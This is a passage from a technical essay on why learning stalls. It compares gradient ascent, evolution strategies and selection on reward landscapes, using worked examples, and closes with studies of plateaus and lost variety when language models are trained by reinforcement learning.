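An experiment by Mei and colleagues shows that training speed depends on the starting point. The policy chooses among three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, it starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% and is close to the optimum after 100 updates. The other run swaps the first two probabilities, so the best option starts at 1% and the second best at 5%. In this run, the policy first moves to picking the second-best option nearly every time, and it takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from that behavior.

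The delay occurs because an option's score grows in proportion to its probability. At the start of the slow run, the average reward is 0.149. Both good options have rewards well above this, but the second best is five times as likely, so its score rises more than four times as fast. Once the second-best option dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best option then has an advantage of only 0.1 and a very small probability, so its score rises slowly. The run involves only one choice, so the delay doesn't depend on two changes working together, and the expected reward rises throughout.

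A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the gap shrinks exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/t. However, the policy converges to a slightly different target. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the ideal policy in this example picks the best option 73% of the time and the second best 27% of the time, for an average reward of 0.97. Exponential convergence can also be slow in practice, because its speed still depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any option.

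### Learning the second step only after the first

Delays become far longer when one choice pays only after the policy has learned another, as in the program written from start to finish. Let A be using kilometres in the writer, with probability p, and B be matching them in the reader, with probability q. The expected reward is again

J = 1 − p + 2pq

Training discourages A until q reaches one half, and the rarer A becomes, the more slowly the policy learns B.

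The formula for how far p falls comes from the log-odds of A and B, u = ln(p/(1 − p)) and v = ln(q/(1 − q)), which are the quantities that a softmax policy adjusts. Under exact gradient ascent they change at the rates

du/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dv/dt = 2p × q(1 − q)

Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem and leaves

(1 + e^u) du = sinh(v) dv

By the time q reaches one half, u + e^u has therefore fallen by cosh(v₀) − 1, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and v₀ is the starting value of v. When p is small, e^u is negligible, so the log-odds of A fall by roughly the same amount. The fall is 1.1 if q starts at 0.2 and 48.5 if q starts at 0.01.

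The table illustrates this for an initial p of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The last two columns give the approximate number of updates until the policy takes A half the time.

| Starting q | Lowest p, ordinary gradient | Updates, ordinary gradient | Updates, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 330 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 1,500 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.0035 | 16,000 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 10^−22 | 5 × 10^23 | 68 |

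No run using the ordinary gradient would ever finish the case in the last row. The policy would look exactly like one at a local peak, but the remedy is different. The natural gradient raises the log-odds of B at a constant speed however rare A is, and it finishes in 68 updates. It would not help at a strict peak, because both gradients point back towards the peak there. Starting with a larger q also works, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the number of updates from 5 × 10^23 to 16,000.

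All these figures assume exact gradients, but real training estimates gradients from sampled attempts. If p starts at 0.1 and q at 0.01, only one attempt in a thousand contains A followed by B. How often language models start with probabilities this low has to be measured.

### Chains of dependent choices

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of delay to a long chain of situations. In most of them, the agent can take an immediate reward of about 0.5 or continue towards a reward close to 1. Continuing yields more reward only if the agent also acts well in the situations that follow. Until it has learned to do so, training makes the agent less likely to continue.

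The delays compound. If the agent needs some number of updates to learn one link, it needs at least roughly that number to the power of 1.5 to learn the link two places further from the final reward. Ignoring constants, if one link takes 1,000 updates, the later ones take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. Li and colleagues proved that the total is at least

(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

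where η is the learning rate and S the number of situations. The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead it looks. The paper does not give values for the constants c₁ and c₂, so the formula describes how the time grows but cannot predict the time for a given problem.

The usual explanations for slow learning do not apply here. The policy starts by giving every action equal probability, training starts equally often in every situation, the agent has at most three actions to choose from, and the gradients are exact. Even so, the agent needs that long to reduce its average shortfall to 0.07, when individual rewards range from −1 to 1.

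The result concerns the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient again does much better, because the number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of situations and grows only polynomially with how far ahead the agent looks. Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the success of PPO and TRPO, two widely used training methods based on similar ideas. The theorem shows that slow progress can be as severe an obstacle as a trap, even on a landscape without poor peaks, but it is weak evidence about methods designed to avoid slowness.

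### Rare rewards

Changing the gradient cannot help much when the policy almost never earns the reward. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) distinguishes two ways rewards can be rare. Rewards are spatially sparse if few actions earn them, and temporally sparse if they arrive only after a long series of actions.

In their model, an agent chooses a series of velocities to reach a target. It pays a small cost for effort and receives a large reward only if it ends close to the target. The policy follows the average policy gradient, with random noise of a fixed size added to each velocity. When the agent starts far from the target, its noisy attempts almost never hit it, so the gradient is tiny. The learning time is then roughly proportional to

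e^(E/2) / E

where E is the squared distance between the agent's typical endpoint and the target, measured relative to how close the noisy attempts have to come. When E doubles from 10 to 20, which means starting only 41% further away, learning takes about 60 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because more of them have to be right at once.

Splitting the same task into more time steps had almost no effect on how long the agent took to reach the target. The agent first learned where to end up and then straightened its path, which took comparatively little time.

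This differs from the result for chains, where looking further ahead makes learning drastically slower, because the steps interact differently in the two models. In the pursuit task, the agent's velocities add up to an endpoint, so the agent can make up for a poor velocity at one step with its velocity at another. In the chain, continuing is worse than stopping until the agent has learned what comes next. The delay therefore comes from early steps that increase the reward only after the agent has learned later ones, not from the length of the task alone.

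Vastola and Rajan also found conditions under which sparse rewards slow learning less. If the target's position varies widely with information that the agent can observe, the weights on that information grow temporarily during training. The agent's endpoints then spread out more and hit the target more often. Learning is still slow, but the time it takes grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Choosing the exploration noise carefully has a similar benefit. The model is simple enough to solve exactly, partly because the agent has separate parameters for every time step, so these results may not transfer unchanged to large networks.

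### Leaps in supervised learning

A closely related theory of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, has the sparse parity as its standard hard case. Each example consists of d random inputs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a few of them, such as x₁x₂x₃. The model is not told which inputs matter. Flipping any one of the three flips the answer, but neither a single input nor the product of any two is correlated with the answer. A model that has found only two of the three relevant inputs therefore predicts no better than one that has found none.

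Suppose a simple model has one weight for each of three relevant inputs, and its success is the product w₁w₂w₃. The landscape has no valley, but it is nearly flat where the weights are small. The slope in w₁ is w₂w₃, which is 0.0001 if all three weights start at 0.01. Under exact gradient ascent, the weights then need about 100 units of time to reach 1. From the same starting weights, a model with two relevant inputs needs only 4.6 units, and one with five needs about 330,000.

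Partial answers can remove most of this delay. Abbe and colleagues described such cases in 2021 as having the staircase property. An example is the target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The input x₁ is correlated with the answer by itself, so the model learns it quickly. A small weight on x₂ then changes the model's estimate of x₁x₂ and immediately improves its predictions, and the same happens with x₃. If success in the simple model is w₁ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₂w₃, all three weights rise from 0.01 to 1 in about 2 units of time instead of 100, as long as each stops at 1. The model still learns all three inputs, but each improves the result as soon as the previous one is in place, which resembles the order of dependence in a conditionally smooth landscape.

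In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced a measure for the cases in between, called leap complexity. When the target is written as a sum of products and the model learns the products in the best possible order, the leap is the largest number of new inputs it has to find at once. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has a leap of 3, because after learning x₁ the model still has to find three inputs together.

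They conjectured that for independent random inputs, training time grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

d^max(leap, 2)

For 1,000 inputs, that gives the following scale.

| Largest leap | Training time, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10^6 |
| 3 | 10^9 |
| 4 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 10^15 |

The largest leap accounts for most of the training time. For a fixed number of relevant inputs, learning them one at a time takes much less training than learning four at once. During training, the loss stays nearly level close to a saddle until the model learns the next group of inputs, then drops. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, under technical assumptions about how training proceeds.

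If the same principle holds for rewards, a grader that gives credit for each correct part could turn one large change into several small ones, but only if the parts can be corrected in an order that earns credit along the way. In the two-unit program, switching the writer alone also loses the point for consistent miles, so the obstacle is a drop in reward as well as the size of the change.

Real data may be easier to learn from than the theory suggests, because relevant inputs in text are rarely independent. A word that matters only in combination with others often carries some information by itself, and such correlations can supply the first steps of a staircase that random inputs lack. Leap complexity explains how a network can stall without being trapped, but its exponents do not estimate how long a language model will take to learn a skill.

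## How a gradient step differs from a blind mutation

A blind mutation is a random change that selection keeps if it improves the score. A gradient step adjusts every parameter at once, each in proportion to its own slope. This difference largely determines how far the biologists' theorem applies to training, because some pairs of changes that stop a mutating population do not stop gradient-based training.

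### Two moves on a smooth landscape

Take a point on a smooth reward landscape and two possible moves from it, a and b. Let g be the gradient there and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the moves are small enough for higher-order terms not to matter, they change the reward by

a alone: g·a + ½ aᵀHa

b alone: g·b + ½ bᵀHb

both: the sum of these two, plus aᵀHb

The extra term aᵀHb is the epistasis ε. Now multiply both moves by a factor s. The slope terms change in proportion to s, and the curvature terms, including ε, in proportion to s². Suppose both moves point downhill, so that g·a and g·b are negative. For small s the slope terms dominate, and the two moves are harmful together as well as alone. They can become useful together only if the reward curves upward along a + b, and then only when

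s > −2 g·(a + b) / (a + b)ᵀH(a + b)

Where the gradient is not zero, reciprocal sign epistasis usually occurs only if the steps are large enough. It can occur with steps of any size if both moves are at right angles to the gradient, because their slope terms are then zero.

Where the gradient is zero, the slope terms vanish and the size of the steps no longer matters. If two small moves, a and b, are each harmful alone but useful together, the reward curves down along a and along b but up along a + b, so the point is a saddle. It is therefore a peak for single mutations but not for gradient ascent.

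### An example with two parameters

Consider the function

f(x, y) = −x² − y² + 3xy

At the origin f is 0. Raising x or y alone by 1 gives −1, and raising both by 1 gives +1. These values are the two-unit program's rewards minus 1, so ε is again 3. A mutator that changes one parameter at a time is stuck at the origin at any step size, because f falls along both axes.

The gradient of f is (−2x + 3y, 3x − 2y). It is zero at the origin, so gradient ascent starting exactly there would stay there too. At (0.01, 0), however, the gradient is (−0.02, 0.03). Ascent from this point first lowers x and raises y until they are nearly equal, then raises both along the diagonal. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves the difference between x and y and increases their sum by 10%, so both pass 1 after 56 steps. Ascent returns to the origin only if it starts exactly on the line y = −x.

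Part of this advantage comes from taking small steps. From (0.01, 0), a mutator that can make fine adjustments can raise y to 0.015, then x to 0.0225, and so on, gaining each time. A mutator that can only change a parameter by a whole unit would lose about a point on any move from (0.01, 0), so it stays there.

A mutator that changes both parameters at random can even leave the origin, since f rises in 27% of directions. But if adding parameters raises the number of directions that fall as steeply as the line y = −x from one to ten, only about one random direction in 29,000 leads up. Gradient ascent from a point slightly off the saddle still needs 56 steps.

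Saddle points slow gradient descent. In this example, starting ten times closer to the origin adds 24 steps. *Evolutionary Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* notes that gradient descent alone may converge to a saddle point, and proves that a version with a population and random mutations escapes. Ordinary training gets random pushes with less computation, from the noise in its gradient estimates.

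### Epistasis depends on the axes

Describe the same landscape by the mean m = (x + y)/2 and the half-difference h = (x − y)/2. The function becomes

f = m² − 5h²

Because no term multiplies m by h, moves along the new axes show no epistasis. A mutator that changes m alone climbs immediately.

A point mutation replaces one whole letter of DNA and cannot be split between two, so the axes of a genetic landscape are fixed. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because rotating the coordinates rotates the gradient with them and leaves the path unchanged. Reciprocal sign epistasis between two weights of a network therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates and may not obstruct training at all.

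Training still has preferred axes, for two reasons. The Adam optimiser, which many language model developers use, scales each parameter's step separately, so its path depends on the coordinates. Limits on the parameters matter more. The expected reward of the two-unit program has the same cross term as f, but its probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the corner where both probabilities are zero is a real local peak.

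### Valleys that stop a gradient

A peak from which the reward falls in every direction holds a gradient as firmly as it holds small mutations. Large mutations may do better. Take a landscape with one parameter,

f(x) = 0.1x + 0.1 cos(2πx)

On a reward landscape with a row of peaks one unit apart, each 0.1 higher than the last, gradient ascent with small steps stops at the nearest peak. If a mutator starts from that peak and draws its steps from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about one mutation in six lands somewhere higher.

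Evolution strategies combine features of both methods. They perturb all the parameters at random, score the perturbed copies and move the original towards the better ones. On average, this climbs a smoothed landscape, in which each point's height is the mean reward of the perturbed copies around it. In the example, smoothing multiplies the ripple's amplitude by exp(−2π²σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the perturbations. Once σ exceeds about 0.31, the valleys disappear.

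Large jumps work well here because the landscape has only one parameter. In a network, a perturbation large enough to cross a valley also disturbs many parameters that were already well set, and the damage may outweigh the gain.

### Whether selection amounts to gradient descent

Two posts in the *Gradient Descent* collection on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagree about how similar selection and gradient descent are. One is from 2021 and the other from 2022.

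The 2021 post describes a hypothetical network with two identical modules and a final stage that produces nonsense unless their outputs agree. A random mutation almost never changes both modules in the same way, so they stay unchanged under selection. The post argues that gradient descent changes both at once, because the direction of steepest improvement keeps them equal.

For a smooth version of this example, let x and y be the same parameter in the two modules and let the reward be

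x + y − 1000(x − y)²

From x = y = 0, raising either parameter alone by 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.09, while raising both by 0.01 increases it by 0.02. The gradient is (1, 1), so a gradient step raises both equally. One commenter objected that this would be extremely slow in practice because every step drifts slightly off the line where the modules agree. The arithmetic supports the objection, since the learning rate must stay below 0.0005 to keep small mismatches from growing, and raising both parameters by 1 then takes more than 2,000 steps. A mutator that changes one parameter by 0.0005 at a time would need 4,000. Large mutations to a single parameter therefore lower the reward, but small enough ones raise it. If the reward depended on whether x and y were exactly equal, it would jump and there would be no gradient to follow.

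Another commenter described two mechanisms that a network could damage only by changing both. If neither change alone affects the reward, the slope along each is zero, and gradient descent makes neither change. A critic replied that the slope along the joint change is then zero too. The two statements are compatible. If the reward is xy, the gradient at the origin is zero, yet raising both parameters by 1 raises the reward by 1. The origin is a saddle point, and training needs a small perturbation to leave it.

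The 2022 post proves that selection follows the gradient under certain assumptions. In the first model, a parent has one mutated offspring, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. As the mutations become very small, the average step points along the fitness gradient. In another model, a whole population exchanges genes, and each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or dies out. The argument for that model assumes that mutations spreading at the same time do not alter each other's effects, which holds for vanishingly small mutations but rules out epistasis.

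A critic replied that the two were not equivalent. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples. If every example pushes two parameters in the same proportion, training always moves them together, while the mutations in the model move them independently. Step sizes also follow a different rule, and real training takes steps that are far from infinitesimal. The critic was also unsurprised that the gradient appeared, because when mutations have no preferred direction, only the gradient can supply one.

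The author answered that natural selection also samples, because variants compete in particular environments, and that a more detailed model could produce correlated changes. Popular optimisers alter the step size anyway. But the author conceded that the noise in the model did not match, and later said the result placed selection within the broad family of stochastic gradient methods.

That weaker claim is well supported. The 2020 theorem of Whitelam and colleagues covers a network that accepts or rejects one mutation at a time. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extends the result to a parent with any number of offspring, where the fittest offspring replaces the parent if it is at least as fit. For small mutations, the average path is again gradient descent, with steps whose size does not depend on the slope. However, these results concern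 mutations so small that reciprocal sign epistasis disappears wherever there is a slope. It can remain where the gradient is zero, but Whitelam notes that the correspondence with gradient descent may fail there. The proofs are therefore little evidence about whether selection and training get stuck in the same places.

### The cost of searching blindly

A search can follow the gradient on average and still be very slow. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, takes about as much computation as two further evaluations of the network, however many parameters it has. Measuring the gradient by changing one parameter at a time takes about seven billion evaluations for a model with seven billion parameters. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman accepts the analogy with evolution and describes backpropagation as a vastly more efficient way to calculate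 the same update.

Keeping only the best mutant can be even less efficient. *ES-ENAS* (2021) proves that on convex problems, which have no traps, estimating an accurate direction from random perturbations takes a number of evaluations proportional to the number of parameters, d. Picking the best of many mutants takes a number exponential in d. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of the gradient.

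But a search can make progress without an accurate direction. Whitelam estimated how much slower hill climbing with one mutant per generation is than gradient descent. The factor is

2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

where the sum runs over all directions. If every direction curves equally, the factor is proportional to the number of parameters. In trained networks, a few directions curve strongly and most hardly at all. The k-th largest curvature is roughly proportional to 1/kᵃ, with measured values of a between about 0.8 and 1.3. For a billion parameters, the formula gives the following.

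| a | Slowdown relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|
| 0 (all directions equal) | 6 billion |
| 0.8 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 130 |
| 1.3 | 25 |

Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction. The curvature measurements on language models contradict that assumption. Still, the estimate suggests that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation blind search needs. Larger populations help only a little, since producing a thousand offspring per generation instead of one makes the climb about eight times as fast but takes a thousand times as much computation per generation.

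### Evolution strategies for language models

Until recently, most researchers assumed that blind search could not train models with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on models with up to eight billion, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. If εᵢ is the random perturbation of copy i and Zᵢ its score, measured in standard deviations from the average of the 30, the update is

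(α/30) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size. They compared this with PPO and with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, GRPO by about 21 and PPO by 17.9. The smallest model solved almost no puzzles at first. GRPO brought it to 0.5% at best and evolution strategies to 14.4%.

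Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight cases. Both studies tested two of the same models on Countdown.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
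| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO figures differ between the studies far more than the other figures do, so much of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found probably came from a weak baseline. In a third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks. After 300 steps, evolution strategies were ahead on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods seem roughly equal on tasks of this kind.

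Evolution strategies and GRPO reach similar accuracy, but Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights about 100 times as far, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy did not drop on the straight line between the two final models, so on these tasks the two methods did not end up on peaks with a valley between them. The researchers' explanation is that a few directions in the space of weights matter for the task and nearly all the rest are flat. Evolution strategies improve accuracy along the few and move at random along the rest. The distance they moved the weights matched that of a random walk to within 4%.

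The wandering can weaken abilities the model already had. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% on a test of earlier abilities, and the decline continued after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

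### Progress when every mutant is worse

Evolution strategies can improve a model even when selection would reject every mutant. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Sudoku and Countdown. At first, a good share of the perturbed copies beat the unperturbed model. Partway through training that share fell to about zero, but the unperturbed model kept improving.

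A simple landscape reproduces the effect. Its reward is the first of 10,000 parameters minus half the sum of all their squares. Every parameter starts at zero, and each of 30 copies perturbs every parameter by about 0.01. Curvature lowers every copy's reward by about 0.5, while the slope in the first parameter makes their rewards differ by about 0.01. All 30 copies score far below the original because the perturbations are too large, even though the original is not at a peak. Subtracting the copies' average score removes the shared loss and leaves the differences, so an update with α = 0.002 raises the reward by about 0.001 on average.

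In Dailey and colleagues' experiments, shorter perturbations produced some better copies, but training made less progress with them. The measured reward changes erratically over very small distances, and this noise hides the differences between nearby copies. Moving a short way towards the single best copy of 30 also worked, though less well than using all 30. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each unit of useful movement in the seven-billion-parameter model comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement.

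*Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to derive that evolution strategies must be ineffective and unstable at this scale, since almost all of each update is perpendicular to the best direction. The experiments show that a model can tolerate this as long as the perpendicular directions are nearly flat. The method may fail when the signal is too weak. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters kept improving with 32 or 64 copies per step but declined with 8 or 16. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training stalls below a certain population size, which depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between answers. The scoring formula is part of the problem, because with only two copies, Z is always +1 for one and −1 for the other, however small the difference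 between their rewards.

Evolution strategies can also use much larger populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method about a hundred times faster on large models by giving the perturbations a simple structure. They trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per step, using only whole numbers, which rules out ordinary backpropagation. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional model they trained by gradient descent, although the two had different designs.

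They also proved that the average update converges to the gradient as the number of parameters d grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge from the gradient on some smooth landscapes. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, add that on a quadratic landscape, the same method's average update equals the gradient for perturbations of any size, so any ability to cross valleys must come from the finer shape of the landscape, as with the ripples above.

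### Guessing around a pretrained model

Some models can be improved with a single round of random weight changes. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly perturbed the weights of pretrained models thousands of times, kept the 50 copies that did best on a small training set, and combined their answers by vote. With the same training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, though each vote takes 50 times as much computation as a single answer. Voting also improved the results of PPO and GRPO.

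The method fails on networks without pretraining and on very small models. Gan and Isola found that small models sit at local peaks of task accuracy, while random perturbations often improve larger models. Pretraining compromises between many tasks, so a pretrained model may be near the top of the pretraining landscape without being at a peak for any one task. Most of the useful perturbations improved some tasks and harmed others.

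Part of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was superficial, since 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from questions the original model had answered correctly in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search on GSM8K and finds lasting improvements in only 12 of 18 models. On average, one in five selected perturbations still helped on new questions. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) links such successes to the small number of directions that matter, which lets a single score guide a search through billions of parameters.

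### Limits that both methods share

Leslie Valiant asked in 2007 which abilities evolution could acquire in a realistic time. In his model, an organism gives a response h(x), either +1 or −1, to each situation x, and f(x) is the ideal response. The organism's performance is the correlation between the two, the average of f(x)h(x). In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants over a limited number of situations. If any mutants outperform the current organism by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a roughly neutral mutant does. A class of functions is evolvable if this process comes close to the ideal from any starting point, in a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

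Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that an algorithm can learn efficiently from correlational queries. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ and receives the average of f(x)φ(x), where f is the target function, correct to within some tolerance. It has no access to individual examples. Queries can simulate evolution because selection uses only the mutants' performance. To prove the converse, Feldman designed mutations whose success or failure reveals the answer to a query, and genomes that store the answers.

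Gradient descent can use queries of the same kind. If a network with output h(x) learns by minimising its squared error, the only part of its gradient that depends on f is the average of

f(x) × ∂h(x)/∂w

for each weight w. This is a correlational query. The policy gradient has a similar form, with the reward in place of f. One pass of backpropagation on a model with a billion weights answers a billion such queries, while a mutant's score answers one. The gradient is far faster, but it obtains the same type of information.

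The parity functions, the hard case for leap complexity, show the limits of this information. With 100 random inputs, there are 2^100 parity functions, one for each set of inputs to multiply together, and no two are correlated. A query can have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million of them, so finding the right one can take about 10^24 queries at that tolerance. Neither evolution nor a gradient of limited precision can do this in practice, even though there is no valley to cross. An algorithm that examines individual examples can find the right function from little more than 100 examples by solving linear equations.

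The limit applies to gradients that average over many examples and carry some error. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on single examples can learn anything an efficient algorithm can, including parities. Their network is a special construction, so ordinary training may still face the limit. Feldman's equivalence guarantees that some well-chosen scheme of mutation can learn whatever correlational queries can, but a population with a fixed set of mutations may get stuck at a reciprocal pair long before it has learned that much.

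## Whether language models get stuck during reinforcement learning

Language models often stop improving during reinforcement learning while many problems remain unsolved. A valley, a plateau and a shortage of successful attempts can all flatten the reward curve, so the cause can't be identified from the curve alone. These obstacles have different remedies, so whether a remedy works is evidence about the cause. Most of the stalls researchers have studied in single language models look like slow learning or too few successes, and the clearest examples of valleys still come from teams of agents that choose independently.

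### Training on checkable answers

In the usual method, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or by running tests on code. Under GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight. An attempt with reward r then gets the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38.

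If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a problem adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 0.8% of its groups of eight contain a success.

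Pass-or-fail rewards also limit where a valley can be. A model that never solves a problem already gets the lowest possible reward on it, so no change can reduce that reward, and the landscape for that problem is flat. A valley requires that the model already earn some reward that a change could reduce, such as from occasional success on the same problem or from success on other problems that depend on the same parameters.

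The program with the two units has such a fallback, because using miles throughout gets a reward of 1. If seven attempts use miles and the eighth switches only the writer to kilometres, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. Training in a valley therefore gets a strong signal in the wrong direction, whereas training on a problem that the model never solves gets no signal.

### Success over many attempts

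*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before training than after it.

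An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the trained model usually fails the second problem in all 256.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The original models' rare successes were mostly genuine. Yue and colleagues examined 25 school mathematics problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

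The average reward, which training maximises, kept rising, so this narrowing is not evidence of a local peak. But it can cause training to stall later, because training cannot reinforce a solution that the model no longer produces.

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how the loss can reinforce itself. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the softmax passes the freed probability to the other tokens, and each token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The score of a token with a probability of 60% therefore rises sixty times as much as that of a token with 1%. Rare but valid continuations gain almost nothing when training corrects errors, and they lose probability whenever it reinforces a common continuation. Eventually they stop appearing in the samples.

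Wang and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, but a softmax never gives an option zero probability. The model could in principle recover by crossing a plateau, though the plateau may be far too long to cross. Wang and colleagues also report that a seven-billion-parameter model's most likely next token matched the reference solution 84% of the time, and that one of its eight most likely tokens did so 97% of the time. This does not support their inference that a model reduced to its top choice would lose about 16% of valid reasoning, because a token that differs from the reference can begin an equally valid step.

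A policy can lose variety even when it makes only one choice. Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, trained a policy to choose among 50 options with three separate clusters of good ones. GRPO put nearly all the probability on a single option, although its objective included a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy and the best policy under that objective would have kept all three clusters. A method that matches probabilities to the options' advantages kept all three. Reciprocal sign epistasis cannot explain the collapse because it requires two changes that interact, and this task has only one choice.

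### Problems that resist training

Training can stall for reasons other than a shortage of successes. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed mathematics problems that models initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. Many remained below 10% even though the model sometimes solved them during training. The table gives the share of these problems that stayed in each group across three repeated runs. The rest changed group between runs.

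| Model | Improved | Stayed below 10% despite some successes | No success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Chen and colleagues called the problems in the third column unlearnable and tested several explanations. They replayed earlier successes so that every group contained one correct attempt and seven wrong ones. They increased the group size to 64, fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from elsewhere, and relaxed two limits on how far an update can move the policy. None of these changes closed the gap with the problems that improved.

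Their explanation is that the model represents these problems poorly. The gradients from its correct attempts had little in common with the gradients from other problems, so progress on those did not carry over. Many of the correct answers also rested on incoherent or wrong reasoning. Low gradient similarity means that training on other problems helps little, but a valley would require that training to do harm.

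In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest of these models in five runs and found that it did improve on the problems labelled unlearnable. Its average training reward on them rose by 0.042 per 100 updates, compared with 0.112 for the hard problems labelled learnable and 0.380 for the easy ones. A separate evaluation found a larger gain of 12 to 13 percentage points over 120 updates. Both gains are clearly above zero, so the model had not reached a peak on these problems.

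The label "unlearnable" is also unstable. It applied to 74 or 228 problems, depending on how Chakma and colleagues combined the five runs. Of 218 problems with no success in at least one run, the reference model solved 116 at least once when given 128 attempts. Part of the difference in gradients also came from measurement, because hard problems have fewer correct attempts to average. With equal numbers of correct attempts, the gradients of easy problems were 1.5 times as similar as those of the problems labelled unlearnable, down from 2.3 times. The experiment used a shorter limit on answer length than the original, so its rates may not apply exactly to the original setup.

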